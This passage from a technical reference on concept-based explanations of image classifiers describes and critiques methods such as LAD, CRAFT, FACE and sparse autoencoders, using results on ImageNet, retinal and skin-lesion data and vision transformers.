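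GRACE is trained so that each reconstruction is closer to its own picture than to others, and the cosine between any two reconstructions matches the cosine between the two original embeddings. It does not aim for exact reconstruction from text embeddings, which Peirone and colleagues argue the modality gap makes impossible. They report gains of 10.6% on a benchmark of agreement with human perception and 7.5% on a video benchmark. The names now depend mainly on the coefficients, which start from CLIP's comparison of picture and word.

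Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Subspaces (SLiCS)*, drop word embeddings from the dictionary entirely. They object that SpLiCE depends too heavily on the choice of words. For each label, such as "animal", SLiCS learns a group of several directions from image embeddings, and a picture without the label must have zero coefficients for the whole group. The labels can come from people or from CLIP's zero-shot classification. Because the directions are learned from image embeddings, the method also works on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. A revised version, *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025), reports that searching with one concept's part of an embedding finds better matches for that concept than searching with the whole embedding, even for finer distinctions than those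 in the labels.

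## Language-Anchored Decomposition: fixing where each named concept appears

SpLiCE and the methods that followed it use words to choose directions. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), from Akash and colleagues, uses words to fix the coefficients, which record where in a picture each named concept appears and how strongly. It then fits the directions to the frozen classifier's activations. LAD handles one class at a time, each with its own vocabulary and directions.

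### From a class name to 25 phrases

The language model GPT-4o-mini receives a class name and returns exactly 25 visual concepts, each two or three words long. The concepts must not include the class name or a synonym. A first filter removes duplicates, vague words such as "object", and most phrases that repeat part of the class name.

A second filter averages the CLIP embeddings of up to 100 pictures of the class and ranks the phrases by their similarity to this average. Going down the ranking, it keeps a phrase only if its cosine similarity to every phrase already kept is below 0.80. If fewer than 25 phrases remain, the language model generates more. After ten such rounds, LAD drops the CLIP filter to fill the list.

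Many of the phrases name parts, such as "maple neck" for the electric guitar. Others describe the setting, such as "crowd in the background" for basketball. Despite the ban on class names, "ambulance text" appears among the phrases for the ambulance.

The language model gets no information about the classifier, so the list describes what the class usually looks like, and the classifier may respond to something else. In an example from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT, which needs no vocabulary, traced the error to two concepts that the paper describes as "dirt" and "ski pants", the latter typical of people shovelling snow. A list of a shovel's visual features would probably not include ski pants.

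### Scoring each position with a red circle

LAD next scores every phrase at every position of the encoder's grid, which is 7 × 7 for ResNet-34. To score a phrase at one position, it resizes the picture to 224 × 224 pixels, draws a thin red circle around the position, and computes the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the marked picture and of text such as "a photo of pointy ears". With 49 positions and 25 phrases, each picture gets 1,225 scores. Stacking the scores for n pictures gives a matrix S with 49n rows and 25 columns, one per phrase.

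The red circle comes from *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2023), which found that it directs CLIP to a region while leaving the rest of the picture visible. The best CLIP model tested matched 58% of the names of birds' body parts to the right positions with circles, and 26% with cropping. Smaller models did much worse. ViT-B/16, the size LAD uses, matched 22% of the names on birds, where guessing would get about 8%, and 34% on a second set of animals, where guessing would get about 13%.

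These percentages suggest that many of the scores are in the wrong place. They are not error rates for S, because the test required CLIP to separate neighbouring points such as the mouth and the nose, and LAD's grid is coarser. The circle also affects what CLIP detects. It raised the share of photographs of people that ViT-B/16 assigned to categories such as "criminal" or "thief" from 24% to 56%.

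The grid of circles comes from Benou and Riklin Raviv's *Show and Tell* (2025). They train a layer to predict the scores from a network's features, then train a new classifier on the predicted scores. On ImageNet, this classifier was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a similarly sparse final layer on the original features. Akash and colleagues object that such a method explains the new classifier but leaves the deployed one unexplained.

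LAD also differs from the earlier methods in using the cosine scores unadjusted. Benou and Riklin Raviv subtract each phrase's mean score over the training pictures. When locating objects from descriptions, Shtedritski and colleagues subtract a region's average score over all descriptions, because conspicuous things such as faces score highly with any description.

### Fitting the directions

The classifier's activations for the same pictures form a matrix A with 49n rows and, for ResNet-34, 512 columns. LAD keeps S fixed and solves

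minimize ½ ‖A − SWᵀ‖², subject to W ≥ 0.

Each column of W is a concept direction. If the third column of S holds the scores for "whiskers", the third column of W becomes the "whiskers" direction. (S and Wᵀ correspond to Z and D in the first section.) LAD finds W by gradient descent and sets any negative entry to zero after each step.

As Fel and colleagues note, NMF becomes convex when one of its two matrices is fixed, so fixing S makes every local minimum a global one. The solution is also unique if no column of S is a linear combination of the others. This resolves the ambiguity of matrix factorization, but only for a given S.

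### New pictures without CLIP

To explain a new picture, LAD keeps W and estimates fresh coefficients Ŝ from the classifier's activations:

minimize ½ ‖A − ŜWᵀ‖², subject to Ŝ ≥ 0.

This step uses neither CLIP nor the phrases. A high coefficient for "whiskers" means the activation at that position contains a lot of the direction fitted for "whiskers". The coefficients therefore describe the classifier's encoder, and CLIP's errors about the new picture can't affect them. But the name now depends entirely on W, so any mistake in fitting W carries over to every picture LAD explains.

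Akash and colleagues compared the scores for 50 pictures before and after this procedure. CLIP's original scores were fairly uniform across concepts, while the re-estimated coefficients varied much more. Akash and colleagues conclude that the encoder, not CLIP, determines which named concepts survive. The encoder does shape the coefficients, because LAD computes them from its activations. However, CLIP's scores were the only link between a column and its phrase, so there is less reason to trust the name the more the new coefficients differ from those scores.

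The best evidence for the names is visual. In several pictures of electric guitars, the map for "maple neck" fell on the neck each time, whereas FACE's leading concept moved from one region to another. Akash and colleagues decided in advance to use the picture with the median insertion score for each class, which reduces the risk of cherry-picking. Still, these are only a few pictures, and comparing the maps with annotated part positions would be a stronger test. Another option is the experiment used for ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), in which people described each concept in one or two words and the researchers measured how well the descriptions agreed.

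LAD also gives each concept in a picture a percentage, computed by multiplying the size of its coefficients by the length of its direction. This percentage is the concept's share of the reconstruction, which can differ greatly from its share of the decision, because a direction may make up much of the activation and add nothing to the class score. For networks that average over positions and then apply a linear head, as ResNets do, Zhang and colleagues show that multiplying a direction by the head's weights for a class gives the direction's exact effect on that class's score.

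### What happens to a feature without a name

The classifier may encode a feature that no phrase in the vocabulary describes. The calculations in this subsection show where such a feature ends up. They are this reference's own analysis, not the paper's.

Take three positions in a picture of a cat. Whiskers appear at the first two, so the scores for "whiskers" are s = (1, 1, 0), and the encoder represents whiskers by the direction w. A pink nose appears only at the first position, u = (1, 0, 0), and the encoder represents it by v. "Pink nose" is not in the vocabulary. The activations at the three positions are

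w + v, w, and 0.

LAD looks for one direction d that reconstructs them from the scores for "whiskers". The third position has a score of zero and doesn't affect the fit, so the error to minimize is

‖w + v − d‖² + ‖w − d‖².

The minimum is the average of the two activations, d = w + v/2. Half of the nose direction has become part of "whiskers". In general,

d = w + ((s · u) / (s · s)) v,

so the unnamed feature stays out only if it never appears where the named one does. With several phrases, each direction absorbs a part of v that depends on how well the phrase's scores help predict where the feature appears. Adding "pink nose" to the vocabulary, with correct scores, would recover w and v exactly.

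The error affects new pictures too. Suppose that w and v have length 1 and are at right angles. Re-estimating the coefficients with d then gives:

| At this position | Correct coefficient for "whiskers" | Re-estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers and nose | 1 | 1.2 |
| Whiskers only | 1 | 0.8 |
| Nose only | 0 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The map for "whiskers" now responds to a nose without whiskers, at half the strength it shows for whiskers alone.

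A deletion test would not reveal the problem. Suppose the head scores "cat" only by the amount of v. At the first position, the reconstruction 1.2d contains 0.6v. Setting the coefficient for "whiskers" to zero removes that component, and the score falls from 0.6 to 0. The result would suggest that the classifier relies on whiskers, although it uses only the nose.

Using raw cosines probably makes the mixing worse. If all the scores lie between 0.25 and 0.27, each number in the reconstruction can vary between positions by a factor of at most 0.27/0.25 = 1.08, because W has no negative entries. Real activations vary far more, and many are zero at one position and large at another. The fit can then do little better than reconstruct the class's average activation at every position, with that average split among the directions. How serious this is depends on the actual range of the scores, which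 is plausibly narrow because the circle leaves the whole picture visible, and CLIP can respond to a cat's whiskers even when the circle is on its tail. Subtracting the mean, as Benou and Riklin Raviv do, would remove the part that all positions share, but it would also create negative scores, which LAD's non-negative S does not allow.

### Results on ImageNet and Places365

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with the three NMF methods described in the first section, giving each 25 concepts per class. Like LAD, ICE factorizes the activations at individual positions. CRAFT and FACE first average the activations over each image crop. They rank concepts by multiplying the concepts' coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the output each concept accounts for.

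The comparison uses ResNet-34 on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, far more than the ten in FACE's own evaluation. It also uses ResNet-50 on 364 categories of Places365, a dataset of scene images. Accuracy here is the share of predictions that stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion | Removals survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
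| ImageNet: LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet: FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet: CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet: ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 10.8 |
| Places365: LAD | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.880 | 2.1 |
| Places365: FACE | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.919 | 1.0 |
| Places365: CRAFT | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 2.1 |
| Places365: ICE | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.631 | 8.5 |

The last column, calculated for this reference, gives roughly how many of the 25 concepts one can remove, starting with the most important, before the prediction fails. It equals (25 × accuracy) − (26 × deletion score), assuming the scores follow the formulas of Bhusal and colleagues.

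On both datasets, LAD scores best on insertion and FACE scores best on deletion. Akash and colleagues attribute FACE's lead on deletion to the fact that it can use any direction that matters to the decision, including uninterpretable ones, whereas LAD uses only a named subset. The whiskers example casts doubt on this explanation. LAD restricts the coefficients during fitting but not the content of the directions, so a named direction can still contain uninterpretable evidence.

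The insertion scores also suggest that this happens. LAD's 0.973 on ImageNet is only 0.007 below the maximum for 25 concepts. Multiplied by 25, this is a total loss of about 0.18 over all the steps, so the top concept alone restores at least 80% of the predictions. A classifier probably couldn't pick the right one of 1,000 labels from tail feathers alone, so the top direction may also contain much of the other evidence for the class. All four methods fit their directions to pictures of a single class, which makes such mixing easy.

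Deletion results were mixed on four other ImageNet networks. LAD and FACE were almost equal on RegNetY-8GF (0.953 and 0.951), but FACE scored higher on ResNet-152 (0.952 to LAD's 0.914) and ResNeXt-50 (0.961 to LAD's 0.867). On MobileNetV3-Large, a small network, LAD scored 0.946, CRAFT 0.804 and FACE 0.781. Akash and colleagues suggest that language stabilizes the decomposition on small networks.

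But on MobileNetV3-Large, CRAFT's and FACE's reconstructions preserved only 84% and 86% of the predictions. Removing concepts can't make a prediction wrong if it already is, so their deletion scores could not exceed about 0.81 and 0.82, and CRAFT's score was almost at its maximum. LAD's advantage on this network comes from its reconstruction accuracy of 0.999, and the scores don't show that it also finds more important concepts.

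### The number of concepts and the cost

Akash and colleagues also varied the number of phrases per class on ImageNet. The column of maximums was added here and follows from the deletion formula.

| Phrases | Insertion | Deletion | Maximum deletion | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.909 | 1.477 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.962 | 1.483 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 1.543 |
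| 100 | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.990 | 1.382 |

Both scores rise with the number of phrases, which Akash and colleagues attribute to a more expressive set of directions. Much of the rise comes from the formulas. As a share of its maximum, the deletion score is 95% with 10 phrases, 94% with 25, and 97% with both 50 and 100. The reconstruction error is more informative. It fell by only 6% from 10 to 100 phrases, and it rose between 10 and 50. We would expect a larger improvement if each phrase added new information about where things are, so the small gain fits the suspicion that the columns of S are nearly alike.

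LAD's fitting step took 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE on the same graphics card. Preparing S takes much longer. The language model takes about 15 seconds to write a vocabulary, and CLIP takes about 1.9 seconds to score 32 pictures on the 7 × 7 grid, or 6.4 seconds on a 14 × 14 grid. A first run is therefore several times slower than FACE, but S does not depend on the classifier, so researchers can store it and reuse it to explain another network with the same grid.

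### Does language select better directions?

To test the language anchor, Akash and colleagues let the coefficients vary as well, which turns LAD into ordinary NMF on the same activations.

| Version | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores from CLIP | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| Learned coefficients | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.507 |

By the conversion above, the drop in deletion means that predictions survive the loss of about 12 concepts with learned coefficients but only about 1.5 with fixed ones. Akash and colleagues conclude that language determines which directions the method finds and guides them towards structure the classifier relies on.

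The experiment shows that the anchor changes the directions, but not that the meaning of the phrases is responsible. The anchored version's coefficients are both fixed and derived from language, while the other version's are free, so either difference could explain the change. The paper reports no version with fixed coefficients that lack the right meaning, such as scores for shuffled phrases or random maps.

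Fixing the coefficients could by itself raise the deletion score. NMF with free coefficients can give ears, eyes and fur a direction each. If the classifier can recognize a cat from any one of them, removing one or two will leave the prediction intact, and the deletion score will be low. Fixed, nearly uniform coefficients blend the activations from many positions, so a few directions may hold most of the evidence for the class. Removing those would destroy the prediction whatever the directions are named. The version with the lower deletion score could then have the better separated concepts.

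The baselines are another reason for caution. The version with learned coefficients is close to ICE in both design and deletion score (0.507 and 0.545). CRAFT and FACE also use NMF without words and reach 0.808 and 0.939, so a high score does not require language.

The starting values of the factorization can affect the deletion score more than the anchor does. For the ImageNet class "golf", Bhusal and colleagues compared random starting values with values computed from the main patterns in the activations, a procedure called NNDSVD. Using NNDSVD raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92, a larger gain than the anchor's. They made this comparison for only one class.

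FACE's penalty for changing the classifier's predictions seems to matter less than Bhusal and colleagues suggest. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the divergence that the penalty is meant to reduce was 0.302 at every weight they tried from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, the weight they use for ImageNet, and it was higher at every larger weight. FACE's lead over CRAFT may therefore come more from its starting values and optimizer than from the penalty.

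LAD also starts W from NNDSVD, which could weaken its names. Gradient descent corrects what the 25 columns of S have in common much faster than what distinguishes them. Akash and colleagues list two step counts for their medical models, the larger of which is 250. If the scores average 0.25 and vary independently by about 0.01, more than 95% of the needed correction to the differences between directions would remain after 250 steps, ignoring the non-negativity constraint. Which direction gets which name would then depend mostly on the order of the starting values. A wider spread of scores or a longer run would avoid this.

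Several controls could separate these explanations. One is to score the cat pictures with phrases written for an unrelated class, such as "brick exterior" and "bell tower", and fit W as before. Shuffling the phrases within a class would not help, because at the exact solution it only reorders the directions. Two other controls are to move the real scores to random positions, or to replace them with random maps that have the same average and spread. Each control should use the same starting values and number of steps as the original. If deletion stayed near 0.90, the gain would come from fixing the coefficients. If it fell towards 0.51, the content of the phrases would matter, as Akash and colleagues believe. Other researchers have already run comparable tests with meaningless names on concept bottleneck models.

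## The same method on eye scans, skin lesions and a vision transformer

The results so far come from convolutional networks trained on everyday photographs. Akash and colleagues also ran LAD on two medical classifiers and a vision transformer. These results bear on a central claim of their paper, that the frozen encoder, not CLIP, determines which named concepts are kept.

### Which concepts survive the fit

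The evidence for this claim is the 50-picture comparison in the previous section, where the re-estimated coefficients were more spread out than CLIP's scores. Akash and colleagues also infer from this comparison that LAD keeps only concepts "causally aligned with the decision".

The spread could arise whatever the phrases meant. Suppose the fit gives "whiskers" the direction (1, 0.9) and "pointy ears" the direction (0.9, 1). Re-estimating the coefficients for three similar activations gives:

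| Activation | "Whiskers" | "Pointy ears" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 0.95 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| (0.8, 1) | 0 | 0.95 |

Because the directions are nearly parallel and the coefficients can't be negative, a small change in the activation turns one concept off and the other on. Swapping the names would give the same spread. LAD's directions may well be this similar, since the scores used to fit them are nearly uniform.

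The coefficients are also on a different scale from CLIP's cosines. Halving the length of a direction doubles its coefficient and leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so part of the spread in the coefficients may reflect only differences in the directions' lengths.

The causal claim needs separate evidence, because the fit doesn't use the classifier head. The encoder can also select only from the 25 phrases that a language model proposes and CLIP filters.

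A more direct test would be to fit the same CLIP scores to two classifiers, one trained on colour pictures and the other on greyscale copies. If the encoder determines the concept weights, "green eyes" should have a lower weight in the greyscale network, while the weight of "pointy ears" should not drop.

### Two medical tests

For the retinal test, Akash and colleagues used ODIR-5K, a set of photographs of the back of the eye, with four disease classes and a normal class. They fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 on 3,376 photographs and tested it on another 843, where it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.755.

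The skin test used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. The classifier, a ConvNeXt-Small, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.846. All photographs of a given lesion were in either the training set or the validation set, so the classifier was never validated on a lesion it had been trained on.

Both tests used BiomedCLIP in place of CLIP. It is a model of the same type, trained on 15 million image-text pairs from biomedical articles. As in the previous section, the last column below converts the deletion scores into the approximate number of concepts, out of 25, that one can remove before the prediction fails.

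| Data and method | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion | Removals survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina: LAD | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.2 |
| Retina: FACE | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.863 | 2.3 |
| Retina: CRAFT | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.850 | 2.9 |
| Retina: ICE | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.455 | 12.9 |
| Skin: LAD | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.418 | 14.1 |
| Skin: CRAFT | 0.980 | 0.940 | 0.366 | 15.0 |
| Skin: FACE | 0.990 | 0.790 | 0.254 | 18.1 |

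Akash and colleagues say LAD leads on retinal images because the signs of eye disease are small, which gives named concepts a specific location. In a photograph of age-related macular degeneration, the map for "drusen-like structures" highlighted yellow deposits near the optic disc, which are a hallmark of the disease. For diabetic retinopathy, the maps for several named concepts highlighted distinct regions.

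As on ImageNet, the scores suggest that the concepts are less separate than they look in the maps. The top concept alone restores nearly every prediction, and removing it breaks roughly 80% or more of them. An explanation that lists several signs of disease may therefore depend almost entirely on one direction.

On skin, LAD's lead over CRAFT is about one concept in 25, and all three methods scored far lower than on the retina. Akash and colleagues attribute LAD's low score to where its maps fall. For the nevus, or common mole, "irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" formed a ring around the lesion and left its pigmented centre inactive. For melanoma, "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" fell on the margin and the adjacent skin. The concepts fell mainly on the lesion itself only for basal cell carcinoma. The researchers argue that removing the border concepts leaves the evidence inside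 the lesion intact, so the prediction holds, and they report this as a limitation.

This explanation doesn't fit the rest of the table well. CRAFT and FACE use neither phrases nor BiomedCLIP, yet their deletion scores fell by 0.48 and 0.61, compared with 0.54 for LAD. So most of the drop probably comes from something the methods share, such as the images or the classifier.

The deletion test also runs the head on a reconstruction that contains only the 25 concepts. This reconstruction preserved every prediction, so the evidence from the interior must be among those concepts, either in lower-ranked ones or in the directions with border names. The insertion score suggests that the concepts are redundant. The top concept alone restores nearly all predictions, yet the predictions also hold when it is removed, so several directions must each contain enough to identify the class.

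The architecture could contribute too. A standard ConvNeXt normalizes its pooled features before the last linear layer, but DenseNet-121 does not. Normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, so (4, 1) and (0.4, 0.1) both become (1, −1). If the deletion test includes this step, normalization scales up whatever remains after deletion, and a small remainder may be enough to preserve the prediction. Training both architectures on both datasets would show how much of the drop comes from the architecture.

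### Why the maps ring the lesion

Even if the border maps don't account for the low deletion scores, they still need an explanation, and the simplest is the vocabulary. "Surrounding redness" describes the skin outside the lesion and "irregular shape" describes its outline, so a correct map for either phrase might well be a ring.

More specific phrases would direct the method to the interior of a lesion. In an example from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), the explanation of a melanoma includes "blue-white veil" and clusters of brown to black dots and globules. Some border evidence is diagnostic, however. The same explanation lists asymmetric borders as evidence for melanoma, whereas LAD's vocabulary assigns "irregular shape" to the benign nevus. The definitions in *CBVLM* (2025), a method that classifies medical images through concepts, place streaks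 at the periphery of a lesion and dots and globules throughout it.

BiomedCLIP may also be poor at locating the part of an image that a phrase describes. LAD depends on how BiomedCLIP responds to red circles, and *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology* (Denner, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2024) tested this on chest X-rays. Drawing a circle around a known finding raised BiomedCLIP's AUROC for identifying it from 0.621 to 0.775 on one test set and from 0.629 to 0.727 on another. For telling malignant lung nodules from benign ones, the AUROC rose only from 0.550 to 0.555.

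BiomedCLIP therefore does respond to circles, perhaps because figures in scientific articles often contain such markers. But Denner and colleagues fitted each circle to an abnormality that a radiologist had already marked, and they didn't test skin or retinal images. LAD uses circles to find where the concept is, which is a harder task.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *MedP-CLIP*, reporting that BiomedCLIP's attention maps are often diffuse and that it locates small areas of disease poorly. They support this with only a few example scans, and use them to argue for their own model, which was trained on 97.3 million pairs of image regions and descriptions. BiomedCLIP still classified 91.95% of the images in their brain-tumour test correctly without any marker, so a model can recognize a disease well even when it locates it poorly.

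The classifier itself might use the border and the surrounding skin. Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation*, trained and tested classifiers on photographs with everything outside the lesion blacked out, and performance fell significantly. They also cite an experiment in which a classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.774 with the lesion removed. The surroundings evidently contain useful information, but this doesn't show that LAD's ConvNeXt uses it.

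In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) found evidence from a lesion's border without using a vocabulary or a CLIP-type model. They applied NMF to a frozen network's activations for separate image patches and trained a new classifier on the resulting concepts. For one melanoma, the three concepts behind the diagnosis resembled a pigment pattern, a lesion boundary and a dark lesion. Image features alone can therefore produce a border concept, but here it appeared alongside evidence from the lesion's interior.

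The vocabulary is the most likely cause of the rings for phrases such as "surrounding redness". It is a less convincing explanation for "fluid filled", which also produced a ring around a vascular lesion. Comparing BiomedCLIP's raw scores with the re-estimated coefficients for the same lesions would show whether the rings appear before the classifier's activations enter the calculation. Repeating the fit with a dermatologist's list of phrases would test whether the vocabulary is the cause.

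### The CLS token and the deletion score

ViT-B/16, the vision transformer that Akash and colleagues tested, divides a picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. It represents each patch by a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token, and adds an extra vector, the CLS (class) token, that belongs to no patch. In each of the network's 12 blocks, a step called self-attention updates every token by adding a weighted mixture of information from all tokens. The head predicts the label from the final CLS token alone.

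Akash and colleagues decomposed the patch tokens just before the last block, left the CLS token unchanged, and then ran the last block and the head. On 500 ImageNet classes, accuracy and insertion were both 0.98, but deletion was only 0.02.

By that point, the CLS token has collected information from the original patches through eleven blocks. Suppose it enters the last block with "elephant" 9 points ahead of the next class, and the patches would add 1 more point. Deleting every concept from the patch tokens removes at most that 1 point, so the model still predicts "elephant". The deletion score would be low whether the concepts were irrelevant to the prediction or had already influenced it in earlier blocks.

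Akash and colleagues acknowledge that this means the deletion score can't be compared with those for convolutional networks, but they treat the high accuracy and insertion scores as evidence of a good reconstruction. The intact CLS token undermines those scores too. A deletion score of 0.02 means that removing concepts loses only about 2% of correct predictions on average. The insertion test starts with all concepts removed, so most predictions are probably correct before it restores any, and random directions might also score close to 0.98. These scores therefore don't show how well LAD reconstructs the patch tokens. It may reconstruct them poorly, because patch tokens normally contain negative numbers, which LAD's non-negative factors can't produce.

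A useful deletion test must stop the CLS token from carrying the removed concept past the edit, for example by removing the concept in every block. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how a CLIP vision transformer recognizes icons for abstract words such as "angry". They named features after concrete things in the icons, such as fire, and intervened on features across the model's layers.

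They then added noise to the features that contributed most to the answer. At one noise level, adding it to features that accounted for half of the measured contribution reduced the probability of the correct word about sevenfold. The same noise in random features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. Named features inside a transformer can therefore affect its output, and LAD's near-zero score doesn't show otherwise.

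*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also tests necessity in CLIP, DINO (an image encoder trained without labels) and a supervised vision transformer, by measuring how well the prediction is preserved without the selected concepts. It combines each concept's activations across token positions, while Ding and colleagues average theirs over patches. Both approaches can test whether a concept matters, but they don't establish where it is in the picture.

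### Diffuse maps in transformers

LAD's maps for ViT-B/16 are also diffuse. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and the map for "cold blooded" fell on the rock and water around a crocodile. LAD computes these maps from the patch tokens before running the last block and the head, so leaving the CLS token intact in the deletion test can't have caused the problem, and a better test wouldn't change the maps.

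Some of the phrases, such as "cold blooded" and a bear's "hunting stance", have no definite location, so it is unclear where their maps should fall. The map for "hunting stance" spread across the entire frame. The map for "yellow peel" did fall on the banana. But the vocabulary can't explain every failure, because "large ears" names a visible part. Akash and colleagues blame the transformer's design, in which self-attention mixes information from the whole picture into every patch token.

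Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, show that this design doesn't rule out localization. They took the patch tokens just before the last block, as LAD does, applied the classifier head directly to each one, and checked whether the correct class scored higher, on average, on the object than on the background. For most of the ViT-B/16 classifiers they tested, it did in about 98% of pictures.

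The result depended on how the network was trained. The object scored higher in only 6.4% of pictures for a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization, a different optimization method, and in 2.0% for CLIP's ViT-B/16. Akash and colleagues identify their network only as ViT-B/16, so it is unclear which pattern it follows. The test is also coarser than theirs, because a network can separate an elephant from the background without separating its ears from its head.

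Schaffer and colleagues also prove, for a small one-block transformer, that training need not favour either pattern. They construct a family of weights, controlled by a number α, that all give the same optimal predictions. The loss is therefore the same for all of them, and minimising it does not favour maps that fall on the object. When α is positive, the object's tokens score higher on average than the background's, and when α is −1 or less, they score lower. The difference approaches zero as α goes to positive or negative infinity.

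Akash and colleagues suggest that a method for transformers should use what the patches pass to the CLS token. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, do this for CLIP. For patch i, they compute

cᵢ = P Σₕ αᵢₕ Wₕ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the normalized patch token. A block runs several attention computations in parallel, and αᵢₕ is the weight that the CLS token gives the patch in computation h. The matrix Wₕ converts the token into what that computation adds to the CLS token, and P maps the result into the space that CLIP shares with text. Comparing cᵢ with the embedding of "elephant" then scores the patch's contribution for that word.

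On COCO photographs, with CLIP's ViT-B/16, the highest-scoring patch fell inside the named object's box 65.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the final patch tokens. Much of this loss occurs within the last block. The output of self-attention pointed to the right box 48.9% of the time, but only 19.2% after the block added it to the tokens' previous contents. So information about location was available inside the network, even though it was hard to read from the final patch tokens. A later section considers probes that recover it.

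Liu and colleagues located whole objects in CLIP, so their result doesn't show that the same approach would find an elephant's ears in an ImageNet classifier. *ConEx* (2026), which computes concept attributions for vision transformers, still calls locating those concepts an open challenge. It points out that dividing an image into 16-pixel patches can split a small part, such as a bird's beak, between tokens that self-attention then mixes. *ViConEx-Med* (2025) addresses the problem during training by giving a medical transformer a separate learnable token for each concept. This may produce better maps, but it requires training a new model.

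## Sparse autoencoders: finding directions first and naming them afterwards

LAD is limited to concepts that a language model has proposed for a class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is not, because researchers name its directions only after training. They may give a direction the wrong name, but this does not affect the direction.

### How the dictionary is learned

An SAE has two tables of weights, an encoder E and a dictionary D. For a representation a, it computes coefficients z and a reconstruction â:

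z = ReLU(aE),  â = zD.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts E and D together to minimize the average over many inputs of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

SpLiCE's objective has the same two terms, but an SAE also learns the dictionary, and once trained it computes the coefficients in a single step. The rows of D usually have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

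For example, a dictionary might have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), with encoder weights (1, −1.5), (−1, 1) and (0.7, 0.65). For the activation a = (1.6, 1.2), the dot products with the encoder weights are −0.2, −0.4 and 1.9, so ReLU gives z = (0, 0, 1.9). The reconstruction is 1.9 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.52, 1.14), with a squared error of 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.19 and the total loss is 0.20. The first two directions could reconstruct a exactly with coefficients of 1.6 and 1.2, but the penalty, and therefore the total loss, would be 0.28. Training therefore favours dictionaries whose directions match common patterns in the data.

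Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero coefficients. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so that inputs have k active directions on average.

### Discover-then-Name: the nearest of 20,000 words

Researchers first used SAEs this way on language models. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to CLIP and added automatic naming. They trained an SAE on a CLIP ResNet-50's embeddings of the images in CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, without using the captions. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, and the SAE learned 8,192 directions. They then embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder and gave each direction the word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it.

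A concept's direction is what the SAE would output if only that concept were present, so it should resemble the embedding of a word that describes the concept. Rao and colleagues were surprised by how well naming directions this way worked, which is understandable given the modality gap.

In a small study, 22 people looked at the top pictures for 15 SAE directions and 9 individual CLIP neurons. They found a common theme more often for the SAE directions and rated the names of those directions as more accurate. Consistency ratings were lower when the cosine between a direction and the word naming it was lower, so a low cosine is a useful warning that a direction may have no clear meaning.

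A comparison with human labels was less favourable. On SUNAttributes, a set of scene photographs with 102 labelled attributes, the named directions had a Jaccard index of 18.3%, compared with 22.0% for scoring each attribute directly with CLIP. The Jaccard index is the number of attributes in both the predicted and human lists, divided by the number in either.

Rao and colleagues also used the names to repair a classifier. They trained it on the SAE's coefficients to distinguish land birds from water birds, using photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. The classifier used five concepts for land birds ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic") and five for water birds ("gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing"). Removing the five of these ten concepts that do not name birds raised accuracy for water birds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%,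 and for land birds on water from 71.3% to 86.6%. Removing the bird concepts instead lowered overall accuracy from 82.8% to 60.8%.

This is better evidence for the names than an ordinary deletion test, because the researchers chose what to remove by reading the names. With shuffled names, they would probably have removed the wrong concepts. However, the result applies to the new classifier, and "clic" shows that even a direction the classifier relies on can have a meaningless name.

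### When the right word is missing

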